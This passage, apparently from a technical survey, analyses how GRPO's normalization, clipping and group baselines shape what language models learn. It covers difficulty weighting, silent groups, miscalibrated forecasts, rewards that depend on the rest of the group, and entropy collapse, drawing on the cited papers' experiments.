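| 50% to 55% | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.050 | 0.192 | 0.054 |

The improvement counts almost twice as much in GRPO's objective at either end as in the middle. GRPO can still push less at the ends, because improvements there are harder to get. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of success on a prompt. The success rate p then changes with that parameter at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent but only 0.0475 when p is 5 percent. GRPO's weights at these two points are 2 and 4.6. Multiplying each rate by its weight gives pushes of 0.5 and 0.22, so the extra weight at 5 percent makes up for only part of the difference in difficulty.

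Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the transformed objectives to p. Every increasing function of p is highest when p = 1, so a flexible enough model, trained to the end, would reach p = 1 under any of them. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

The weights can still matter if training stops early, or if getting better at one problem makes the model worse at another. Both are likely in practice, since nobody trains until every problem is solved and all prompts share the same parameters. But the formula alone doesn't show how large the effect would be, and Davis and Recht call it hard to guess. They also show that a larger stabilizing constant in the denominator moves GRPO's objective back towards plain p, so two laboratories could both divide by the standard deviation and still weight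 problems somewhat differently.

### Dividing by the mean instead

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, a rule that does give the most weight to hard problems. It subtracts the group mean from each reward, as GRPO does, but divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation. By the same algebra as before, the multiplier on s̄₊ − s̄₋ becomes 1 − μ. In a group of eight, this is 0.875 with one correct answer, 0.5 with four and 0.125 with seven. A group with no correct answers still produces no update.

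The link with log p comes from a series:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k sampled answers all fail, so one minus it is pass@k, the chance that at least one is correct. Raising log p therefore means raising the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on, while ordinary reinforcement learning raises only pass@1.

With a finite group, MaxRL keeps as many terms as there are sampled answers, or one fewer if the rule subtracts the mean and skips groups with no correct answer. Sampling more answers therefore brings the objective closer to log p, whereas under plain accuracy maximization it only reduces noise. *RL2ML* (2026), a follow-up, builds its own family of methods on this exact correspondence between group size and objective.

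The MaxRL researchers compared their own rule with GRPO and RLOO, which uses the leave-one-out baseline without dividing by anything. RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's up to a constant factor, so comparing GRPO with RLOO comes close to isolating the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

In one experiment, a transformer with about 3 million parameters was trained on a million mazes to find paths through them. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. In another, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model, was trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them at around 30 and finished higher.

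The larger test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, with 16 answers per prompt and 1,000 training steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. Its pass@k was also higher than that of both the starting model and the GRPO-trained model in seven of eight model-benchmark combinations. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to find a correct answer as often as MaxRL did, assuming a perfect checker to pick out the right one.

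These results come from the inventors of the method and cover models of up to 4 billion parameters, but they show that the choice of divisor can affect what a language model learns. On 500 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the researchers plotted the size of each prompt's gradient against its success rate. MaxRL's gradients were largest on the problems that the model almost never solved. GRPO and RLOO did not concentrate their gradients there, which supports the reading of GRPO as a compromise between plain accuracy and a strong emphasis on hard problems.

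### How much weight moves on real problems

The effect of the division on a whole training set depends on how many of its problems have extreme success rates. Bay and Yearick estimated this for Big-Math's 215,608 mathematics problems, using success rates from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. They gave a problem with success rate p a push of p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO and √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO, then added up the problems' shares of the total push. These are the large-group values in the one-parameter model.

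| Share of the total push | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme problems (success rate below 10% or above 90%) | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Medium problems (40% to 60%) | 22.8% | 17.5% |

So in the limit of large groups, dividing by the standard deviation nearly doubles the share of training that goes to extreme problems. With groups of eight, the share rises only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent. Small groups on extreme problems are often silent, meaning that all the answers get the same reward and the group yields no update. The probability of a silent group is

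$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

At a success rate of 5 percent and G = 8, two groups in three provide no learning signal, and GRPO's average gradient is only 54 percent of the arcsine objective's. Reaching 95 percent would take a group of 69 answers, compared with 11 for a problem that the model solves half the time. The textbook description of GRPO as maximizing arcsin √p is therefore inaccurate for very hard or very easy problems when groups are small.

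Across Big-Math, silent groups are common:

| Answers per group | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Bay and Yearick checked the formula by drawing smaller groups from the 64 recorded attempts, which gave 43 percent for groups of eight. For 11.2 percent of the problems, Llama's attempts either all failed or all succeeded. Some of these problems would yield a signal in a large enough group, although Bay and Yearick describe them as silent at any group size. A problem with a true success rate of 2 percent, for example, would go unsolved in 64 attempts more than a quarter of the time.

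The researchers then simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with starting success rates taken from Big-Math and eight samples per group. Each prompt had its own single parameter, and the simulation involved no text. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO to 0.88. The share of silent groups rose towards one as the prompts became easy.

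Neither exercise is a language-model experiment. The Big-Math figures come from applying a formula to recorded success rates. In the simulation, each prompt had its own parameter, so updates on one prompt could not affect the others, and the weights changed only how fast each prompt improved. Part of GRPO's lead may also come from its larger steps. Since σ is never above 0.5, GRPO's multiplier is at least twice Dr. GRPO's in every mixed group, so at an equal learning rate GRPO would have improved faster on every prompt, including the medium ones.

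DAPO handles silent groups with dynamic sampling, which samples more prompts than it needs and fills each batch with groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. This avoids empty updates, but it doesn't change the weighting of mixed groups, because DAPO still divides by the standard deviation. Dynamic sampling also requires more samples. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, a version that redrew silent groups learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

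### The bias in the groups that remain

Silent groups may also cause a less obvious problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, point out that the groups that do produce an update are an unrepresentative sample. On a hard prompt, most silent groups are ones in which every answer failed. The groups that remain make the model look better at the prompt than it is. Their average success rate is

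$$\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid\text{mixed group}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, this comes to about 0.18. The baseline in these groups is too high by 0.08 on average, which makes the advantages too low by the same amount. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.9, the error is equally large in the other direction. If the success rate is below 1/G, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, since even one success puts the group mean at 1/G.

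Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too light a penalty. They prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias, and argue that the bias can make the model learn too little from hard prompts and too much from easy ones.

The under-crediting is real, but dropping silent groups causes little of it. Before any division, a correct answer to a prompt with p = 0.1 should get an advantage of 0.9, but in mixed groups of eight it gets 0.79 on average. Almost all of this shortfall comes from including the answer's own reward in the group mean, which scales the advantage by a harmless factor of (G − 1)/G, here 7/8. Dropping silent groups mainly affects the wrong answers, whose average penalty on this prompt becomes −0.17 instead of −0.1.

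This also doesn't mean that the model learns too little from hard prompts. A prompt's total push over many groups equals the fraction of groups that are mixed times the average push in a mixed group. Silent groups contribute zero, so ignoring them leaves that total unchanged. When dynamic sampling replaces them with groups from other prompts, each prompt's share of the training stays the same on average. If the trainer instead resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, hard prompts gain weight, and the prompt with p = 0.1 would get about 1.8 times its usual push.

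GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation, which gives successes on very hard prompts a smaller advantage than the true standard deviation would. A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of √7, or 2.65, however unlikely it was. With the true standard deviation, a success on a prompt with p = 0.01 would get 9.9. The same small-group effect cuts the share of training on extreme problems from 24.7 to 17.0 percent in Bay and Yearick's figures. It partly offsets the difficulty bias and moves GRPO back towards plain accuracy.

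Yang and colleagues also looked for the bias in real samples. They took two mathematics datasets and picked 50 prompts from each that Qwen3-4B-Base had answered correctly exactly once in eight tries. They then sampled 128 answers to each prompt. If the model's true success rate on these prompts were usually below one in eight, most prompts should have had fewer than 16 correct answers. Only 24 of the 50 did in one dataset, and 15 in the other. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns groups from a prompt with a given success rate, but it gives little sign that prompts with one success in eight are usually harder than they look.

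### What the correction gained

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, HA-DW, that keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy and compares each group's accuracy with it. If a group did worse than the estimate, the method increases the credit for its correct answers and reduces the penalty on its wrong ones. If the group did better, it does the opposite. The adjustment grows exponentially with the gap. With a running estimate of 0.5 and a group with one correct answer in eight, the method multiplies the credit for that answer by 1.45 and the penalties on the wrong ones by 0.69, before applying a constant scaling factor.

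The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 answers per group | 46.5 |
| GRPO, 16 answers per group | 47.0 |
| GRPO with HA-DW on hard prompts only | 48.2 |
| GRPO with HA-DW | 48.7 |
| GRPO with HA-DW, same number of generated tokens as GRPO | 48.0 |

HA-DW also makes answers slightly longer, but the last row shows that this accounts for only part of the gain. Accuracy also rose from 49.6 to 52.5 percent on Qwen3-8B-Base and from 25.7 to 27.1 percent on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On MATH500, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's improvement came from the harder problems, where it gained 3.4 points. Yang and colleagues repeated their comparisons on this model over five runs and report statistically significant gains.

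The gains from HA-DW look solid, but they are weak evidence that the bias was harmful. HA-DW is a rough reweighting, not an exact correction of the baseline, and rewarding successes on hard problems more might help even if the baseline were perfect. MaxRL also gives hard problems more weight and beat GRPO, and its justification has nothing to do with excluding groups whose answers all get the same reward. A more direct test would correct the baseline exactly while holding each prompt's total weight fixed.

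### What could remain in a finished model

If dividing by the standard deviation has a lasting effect, it should appear in the model's success rates on individual problems. Compared with an otherwise identical model trained without the division, a GRPO model should have improved more on problems that started out very hard or very easy, and less on those in the middle. The difference should be greater with larger groups. The bias that Yang and colleagues describe would instead cause the model to learn hard problems less well than the objective was designed to achieve, though the arithmetic above gives little reason to expect this bias from silent groups alone.

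The closest measurement so far is in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which tracked the success rate on each prompt during training. Under GRPO the rates moved towards 0 and 1, so the model solved a given problem nearly always or nearly never. Under MaxRL, the paper's own method, they stayed spread out. RLOO also pushed the rates towards 0 and 1, and it does not divide by the standard deviation, so the pattern cannot be a signature of that division.

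These researchers also conjecture that GRPO's extra weight on very easy problems contributes to the drop in pass@k that often accompanies training. In their GSM8K runs, however, pass@k also fell heavily under RLOO, which lacks that extra weight. The drop can therefore happen without the weight, though the weight may make it worse.

Experiments that change only the division by the standard deviation, and then examine the model by problem difficulty, would give clearer evidence. The Dr. GRPO runs also removed length normalization, and the longer answers that Park, Kaur and Arora saw on Countdown could have many other causes in a finished model. Bay and Yearick say the natural next test of their predictions is a full language-model run that records silent groups and the push at each level of difficulty.

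Even a clear result from such a run would be hard to apply to a released model. The prediction is about improvement relative to the starting model and to an otherwise identical model trained without the division, and outsiders usually have neither that second model nor the training problems. A model might be unusually good at hard problems and mediocre at medium ones because of its training data, or because its trainers chose to emphasize hard problems.

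## Overconfidence and magnified small differences when rewards are random or graded

With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but every group containing both correct and wrong answers still pushes the model towards the correct ones. Other rewards are graded or random. An essay can score anywhere between 0 and 1, and a forecast's score depends on what happens afterwards. With these rewards, the division can magnify differences that are too small to matter, and can even favor answers that earn less on average.

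### Graded rewards lose their scale

Suppose three answers to a prompt score 0, 0.5 and 1. GRPO subtracts their mean, 0.5, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.41, which gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Three answers that score 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 get the same advantages because their standard deviation is only 0.041. Without the division, the advantages in the second group would be a tenth as large as in the first.

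A right-or-wrong checker would probably give three such similar answers the same reward, so the group would provide no training signal. A language model that grades on a scale rarely gives answers exactly the same score. If its scores differ by a few hundredths for no good reason, GRPO turns that noise into a full-sized update. The problem should get worse during training, as the answers to a prompt become more alike.

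Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, stopped dividing by the standard deviation for this reason. They trained models on instruction following, writing and decision support using GSPO, which computes advantages within a group as GRPO does. The reward, between 0 and 1, combined a judge's verdicts on a list of criteria, an overall quality score and automatic checks of explicit constraints. They subtracted the group mean from each reward and multiplied the result by 6. This matches GRPO when the group's standard deviation is 1/6, or about 0.17, and gives groups with closer scores a smaller update.

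Four models trained this way gained an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five benchmarks. Those runs all omitted the division, so they show only that training works without it. Weng and colleagues report that a separate experiment supports removing it.

### Teaching a model to state probabilities

The best evidence of harm comes from forecasting. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of an event. The reward for a prediction p̂ is log p̂ if the event happens and log(1 − p̂) if it does not. The average reward is highest when p̂ equals the true probability p, so a sound algorithm should produce calibrated forecasts.

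A small example shows how the division spoils this. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and half the answers in a group give a probability of 70 percent while the other half give 90 percent. All the answers are scored against the same outcome.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for "70%" | Reward for "90%" | Advantage of "90%", no division | Advantage of "90%", GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
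| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.357 | −0.105 | +0.126 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 0.3 | −1.204 | −2.303 | −0.549 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.611 | −0.765 | −0.077 | +0.4 |

The overconfident forecast usually earns a slightly higher reward than the alternative, but occasionally earns a much lower one. Without the division, the large losses outweigh the small gains. GRPO scales both to the same size, so only their frequency matters, and the overconfident forecast gets the higher average advantage despite its lower average reward.

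The same reasoning shows where the forecasts end up. Suppose they cluster around a value m, with a small standard deviation s. The rewards then have a standard deviation of about s/m if the event happens and s/(1 − m) if it does not. The average gain in advantage from a slightly higher forecast, per unit of increase, is

$$\text{no division: }\ \frac{p}{m}-\frac{1-p}{1-m}\qquad\qquad\text{GRPO: }\ \frac{2p-1}{s}$$

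The expression without the division is zero when m = p, so the forecasts settle at the true probability. The GRPO expression does not contain m. It is positive whenever p is above one half, so the forecasts keep rising until they reach the highest value allowed. When p is below one half, they fall to the lowest.

Bereket and Leskovec found this in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own randomly chosen probability, and the model was a simple table of parameters that picked a forecast between 1 and 99 percent for each category. Under GRPO, it learned to forecast 99 percent for every category whose probability was above one half and 1 percent for every category below.

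They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real biology experiments. The model had to estimate the probability that reducing a gene's activity with CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, would strongly affect a given pattern of gene expression in cells. The test genes were absent from the training data. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

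| Training | Simulation | CRISPR experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

An error of 0.239 is about what a model would get by always giving the likelier outcome a 99 percent chance. If the true probabilities of those outcomes are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, they average 75 percent, which is 24 points below the forecast. Accuracy in picking the likelier outcome was nearly the same for all four methods, at about 75 percent in the simulation and 67 or 68 percent on the CRISPR data, so a benchmark that records only accuracy would not reveal the overconfidence.

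The CRISPR figure for GRPO comes from a late checkpoint, chosen to match the other methods, although GRPO's reward on validation data had started to fall early in training. Stopping sooner might have given a better-calibrated model, but the falling reward is a sign that GRPO was no longer optimizing what it was supposed to. Clipping does not seem to be responsible, since changing the clipping limits and the number of updates per round did not change GRPO's error in the simulation.

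This is stronger evidence of an artifact than the Dr. GRPO experiments on length. The formula predicts the direction of the effect, and removing only the division eliminated the effect in both experiments. An outsider without access to the training data could also look for the effect in a finished model by comparing the model's forecasts with actual outcomes.

Overconfidence can have other causes, and Bereket and Leskovec tested each model only on the task it was trained for. Their derivation also requires a reward for stated probabilities, which ordinary training on mathematics does not provide. The effect could serve as a signature in a model known to have been trained to forecast with such a reward, but it is no basis for predicting the calibration of GRPO models in general.

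### Credit for lucky guesses

A model can also earn reward by chance when it guesses the correct answer. If only one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer in an evenly split group. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) call the credit that goes to guesses the "spurious advantage" and argue that it teaches models to guess rather than reason.

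On a question with four options, random guessing gets four of 16 answers right on average, so a single success is no evidence of reasoning. Wang and colleagues also found that 56 percent of the problems in their mathematics training set have answers from a limited range, such as small integers. Most of these answers are still hard to guess. A random integer from −10 to 10 matches an answer in that range less than 5 percent of the time, and always answering "2" scores 2.7 percent on the whole set. The paper gives 20.6 percent for random guessing among the ten most common answers, but this appears to be the share of problems that those answers cover together. One random guess would be right about 2 percent of the time.

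The large advantage does not by itself favor guessing, because if reasoning succeeds more often than guessing on a prompt, it also earns a higher average advantage there, with or without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage and divides an equal total penalty among the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues compared it with other methods by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 7,500 mathematics problems. SAT-Math and AQuA are multiple-choice tests, while MATH-500 has open-ended questions. All figures are percentages.

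| Training | Average of eight benchmarks | SAT-Math | AQuA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.24 | 65.62 | 29.53 | 56.60 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23 | 68.75 | 25.98 | 55.60 |
| DAPO | 36.27 | 71.88 | 36.22 | 55.40 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 71.88 | 35.43 | 53.60 |

SignBalance scored higher than GRPO on the multiple-choice tests but lower on MATH-500. On Qwen2.5-3B-Base, it averaged 43.8 percent, compared with 42.8 for GRPO. When used to train a search agent, it averaged 37.8 percent, compared with 36.4 for the best of six other methods.

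These results do not show that the division caused the problem. Dr. GRPO, which drops it, did no better than GRPO on average, and DAPO, which keeps it, did at least as well as SignBalance on both multiple-choice tests shown here. Even without the division, rare successes would still get extra credit, since a lone correct answer in a group of 16 would get 1.9 times the advantage of a correct answer in an evenly split group.

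SignBalance also changes how much weight each prompt gets. By the same algebra as for GRPO and MaxRL, its multiplier on the difference between correct and wrong answers is proportional to μ, the share of correct answers in the group. It therefore weights easy prompts most, whereas MaxRL weights hard ones most. Both methods beat GRPO in their inventors' tests, so neither result is good evidence about whether GRPO should give more weight to easy prompts or to hard ones.

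### When the small difference matters

Sometimes a small difference in reward reflects something the model has to learn. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to use software tools, using the sum of two rewards. One scored the correctness of the tool calls from −3 to 3, and the other gave 1 point for following the required output format. The table shows the results on a tool-calling benchmark, averaged over five runs.

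| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model learned to call tools nearly as well as under GRPO but never learned the format. The difference in scale between the two rewards may explain much of this. If four answers are equally correct and only one follows the format, that answer gets an advantage of 1.73 under GRPO and 0.75 without the division. If instead one answer scores 3 for correctness, the others score −3, and all four match on format, the best answer still gets 1.73 under GRPO but gets 4.5 without the division. So when answers tie on correctness, GRPO gives a difference in format as much weight as the largest difference in correctness, while the undivided rule gives it a sixth as much.

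This would explain slow learning better than complete failure. The final score of 0 percent is below the untrained model's 4.74 percent, so something also pushed the model away from the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that removing the division made training unstable.

GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then normalizes over the whole batch. This also helps with a problem that removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation cannot fix. If a model earns one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer, a long correct answer and a short wrong one both total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage within a group, with or without the division. In the paper that introduced GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was trained on mathematics with these two rewards. It reached 29.4 percent on AIME with GDPO and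 23.1 percent with GRPO, and its answers exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO.

The tool-calling result is compatible with the experience of Weng and colleagues, who did not need the division to keep one reward from outweighing another because they put all their rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 before combining them. The division seems to help when the small differences it magnifies reflect real requirements, and to harm when they are noise.

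### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some trainers encourage variety by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the others in the group. Each answer's reward then depends on the other answers, so subtracting the group mean is no longer harmless.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show what happens instead. Let own(y) be the reward that an answer y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward that the other answers in its group can expect. On average, training raises the probability of answers for which

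$$\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y)$$

is high. To maximize the group's total reward, α should be 1. Under GRPO it is −1/(G − 1), because the mean that GRPO subtracts contains the other answers' rewards. An answer therefore gains credit by lowering the rewards of the others.

A bonus for being different raises the reward of both answers in a pair. Its proper weight is 1 + 1 = 2, but GRPO gives it 1 − 1/(G − 1). The bonus therefore gets none of its proper weight in groups of two, a third in groups of four, three sevenths in groups of eight, and less than half in groups of any size.

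The same error affects models that should reproduce a range of opinions. Suppose 60 percent of people choose answer A and 40 percent choose B. One suitable reward is twice the share of people who give the model's answer, minus the fraction of the other answers in the group that match it. Maximizing the group's average reward would make the model choose A 60 percent of the time. The formulas that Gao and colleagues derive give these shares under GRPO:

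| Answers per group | 2 | 4 | 8 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A | 100% | 80% | 73% | 70% |

Gao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions as a randomly selected adult from a given country would. Before training, the model's squared error against the real distribution of opinions was 0.20. GRPO with two answers per question raised it to 0.49, because the model nearly always gave the majority answer. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with what it adds to the group, lowered the error to 0.08. With groups of four or eight, GRPO's error was 0.18.

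These GRPO runs subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. Adding the division left the error at 0.51 with two answers and 0.21 with four, so subtracting the mean causes the error. RLOO has the same flaw, so this loss of variety could not identify GRPO specifically.

A bonus for variety can even reduce variety. When GRPO samples two answers per prompt and the reward multiplies quality by a diversity factor, the advantage depends on which answer is better, and the distance between the answers only magnifies the preference for the better one. On NoveltyBench, a test of variety in open-ended answers, the number of distinct answers in ten attempts fell from 4.3 before training to 2.7 under GRPO, while Team-GRPO reached 4.6. Asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten attempts.

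## Entropy collapse and the loss of variety in sampled answers

Training with GRPO can make a model's answers to the same prompt more and more alike, even with a plain right-or-wrong reward. Researchers usually track this through policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. At one position in an answer it is

$$H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. If the model is torn evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. At 90 and 10 percent it is 0.33, and at 99 and 1 percent it is 0.06. The figures that papers report are averages over all the positions in the sampled answers. A steep early fall towards zero goes by the name of entropy collapse. It also weakens GRPO's own training signal, because near-identical answers tend to get the same reward and so form silent groups.

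### How learning what works lowers entropy

A language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose an update changes the logit of token a by Δz(a). To a first approximation, entropy then changes by

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a\pi(a)\big(\log\pi(a)+H\big)\,\Delta z(a)=-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z(a)\big)$$

The two expressions are equal because the average of log π(a) is −H. Entropy therefore falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, add the last step. Under the policy gradient, a token's logit changes by the learning rate η times its probability times its advantage A(a), which gives

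$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

A hypothetical model starts a solution with algebra 80 percent of the time and with trial and error 20 percent of the time. Algebra succeeds 60 percent of the time and trial and error 30 percent. The average success rate is 54 percent, so algebra has an advantage of +0.06 and trial and error has an advantage of −0.24, before any division by the standard deviation. The covariance is +0.021, and entropy falls. If the success rates were swapped, the covariance would be −0.021, and entropy would rise until the model chose trial and error 50 percent of the time, then fall.

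Entropy falls systematically only if likely tokens tend to have higher advantages. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) partly attributes the fall to common tokens being sampled, and so reinforced, more often, but it also proves a result that rules this out as a sufficient cause. With two tokens at 90 and 10 percent, reinforcing the rare token raises entropy nine times as much as reinforcing the common one lowers it. The rare token is sampled a ninth as often, so the effects cancel on average. The same cancellation holds for any distribution.

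A pretrained model's favored answers are usually right more often than the ones it rarely gives, so rewarding correct answers tends to concentrate probability on answers that were already likely. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and found that the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage stayed positive throughout. It was largest early on, when entropy was falling fastest, and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. The fall in entropy can also be self-reinforcing because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a more concentrated model samples fewer rare tokens and so has fewer chances to reinforce one that works.

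*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) casts some doubt on how well the formula describes real training. It reports generally weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy from one step to the next. It suggests this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses optimizers that rescale each parameter's update. This is a problem for predicting individual steps, but less so for explaining the long decline, which needs only the sign of the covariance to be right on average.

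If an artifact is a change that the reward does not favor, most of this decline is not one. Rewarding correct answers trains the model to stop giving wrong ones, which leaves it fewer answers to choose from. However, the reward does not favor either of two equally reliable ways of reaching a correct answer, so if the model loses one, something other than the reward must have removed it.

### The upper clipping limit holds back rare tokens

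Clipping is the part of GRPO's formula most likely to remove variety that the reward does not penalize. It puts an upper limit, usually 1.2 but 1.28 in DAPO, on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so a rare token has much less room to gain probability than a common one.

| Old probability | Probability at which a limit of 1.2 stops the push | Probability at which a limit of 1.28 stops the push |
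|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 (out of reach) | 1.152 (out of reach) |

The token at 0.9 can rise to 1, a gain of 0.1, without reaching either limit. The token at 0.01 can gain 0.002 under the usual limit and 0.0028 under DAPO's. If it reached the limit in every round of sampling, it would need 22 rounds to get from 1 percent to 50 percent under the usual limit and 16 under DAPO's. In general, a token can gain at most ε times its old probability (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Exploration vs Exploitation*).

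That bound is slightly too strict, because clipping removes only the token's own gradient, and only once the ratio has passed the limit. A large step can overshoot the limit, and updates to other tokens can move the probability further.

The lower limit, 0.8, instead slows the disappearance of rare tokens in wrong answers. Once a penalized token's probability has fallen from 0.01 to 0.008, the penalty stops lowering it for the rest of the round. DAPO raises only the upper limit, which lets the probability of rare tokens in correct answers rise further.

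In practice, clipping does fall mainly on rare tokens. *CE-GPPO* (2025), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports this for a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 trained on mathematics and code. Its method restores part of the gradient that clipping removes. Restoring more of the gradient for tokens above the upper limit made entropy fall more slowly, and restoring more for tokens below the lower limit made it fall faster, as expected from the argument.

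### Random rewards isolate the clipping effect

With a real reward, clipping and learning both change entropy, so their effects are hard to separate. A random reward removes the effect of learning, because when a coin toss decides which answers count as correct, the covariance between an answer's advantage and its probability is zero on average. Any steady change in entropy must then come from another part of the formula, such as clipping.

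In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove that under random rewards the upper clip lowers entropy and the lower clip raises it. They assume that the reward is independent of the answer and that the advantages are symmetric around zero. They also keep only first-order effects, treat every token at every position as having its own parameter, and consider a model that has moved a single step from the one that generated the answers.

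One condition of the theorem is that a single token must dominate at each position. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that token must have a probability of at least about 98.7 percent. Such dominance is common in language models because the preceding text nearly determines most tokens. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single token had at least 99 percent of the probability at 63 percent of positions before training and at 86 percent after 360 steps. Random rewards left entropy roughly constant in a model with freshly initialized weights, whose probabilities are almost uniform and so do not meet the condition.

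Experiments agree with the theorem even well outside its assumptions. With both limits at their usual distance of 0.2, the upper clip had the stronger effect, and random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Park, Kim and colleagues also copied a model and its optimizer state midway through training, then gave each copy the same next update with different clipping, using real rewards instead of random ones. In that single update, turning on the upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and turning on the lower clip raised it by about 0.0006.

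Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where random rewards lowered entropy with clipping and raised it without. They trace the rise to second-order effects that the covariance formula leaves out. In a choice between two options, unclipped random updates lower entropy on average if the likelier option has less than 82.4 percent of the probability, and raise it if the option has more. A pretrained model is mostly in the second situation. (Random rewards have also improved the scores of some Qwen models, but that has more to do with the starting model than with clipping.)

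The clip is therefore an artifact, because it changes the model in a predictable direction even when the reward contains no information. Its effect on ordinary training is less clear. When Park, Kim and colleagues removed the upper clip and used real rewards, entropy still fell, although less than with the clip.

### How much can clipping do if it rarely acts?

Chen and colleagues report that clipping usually affects less than 1 percent of tokens in GRPO training, and never more than 0.2 percent in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With only one update per batch of answers, it affects none. Luo and colleagues therefore describe DAPO's higher limit as largely inactive when training stays this close to the model that generated the answers.

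Entropy can collapse without clipping, though clipping can add to the collapse. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version of GRPO that made one update per batch, which leaves clipping with no effect, and the model's entropy approached zero within the first 1,000 steps. Cui and colleagues removed clipping from the objective in the experiment where they measured the covariance, and entropy still fell from start to finish.

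Clipping could easily matter even if it affects only 0.2 percent of tokens, provided those tokens have high covariance, because the covariance is very unevenly distributed. For Qwen2.5-7B at the first training step, it averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02 percent. Cui and colleagues used this in two methods. Clip-Cov drops some high-covariance tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. The methods altered the treatment of only one token in 10,000 to one in 500, but they changed the entropy curve greatly. After entropy under GRPO had leveled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high.

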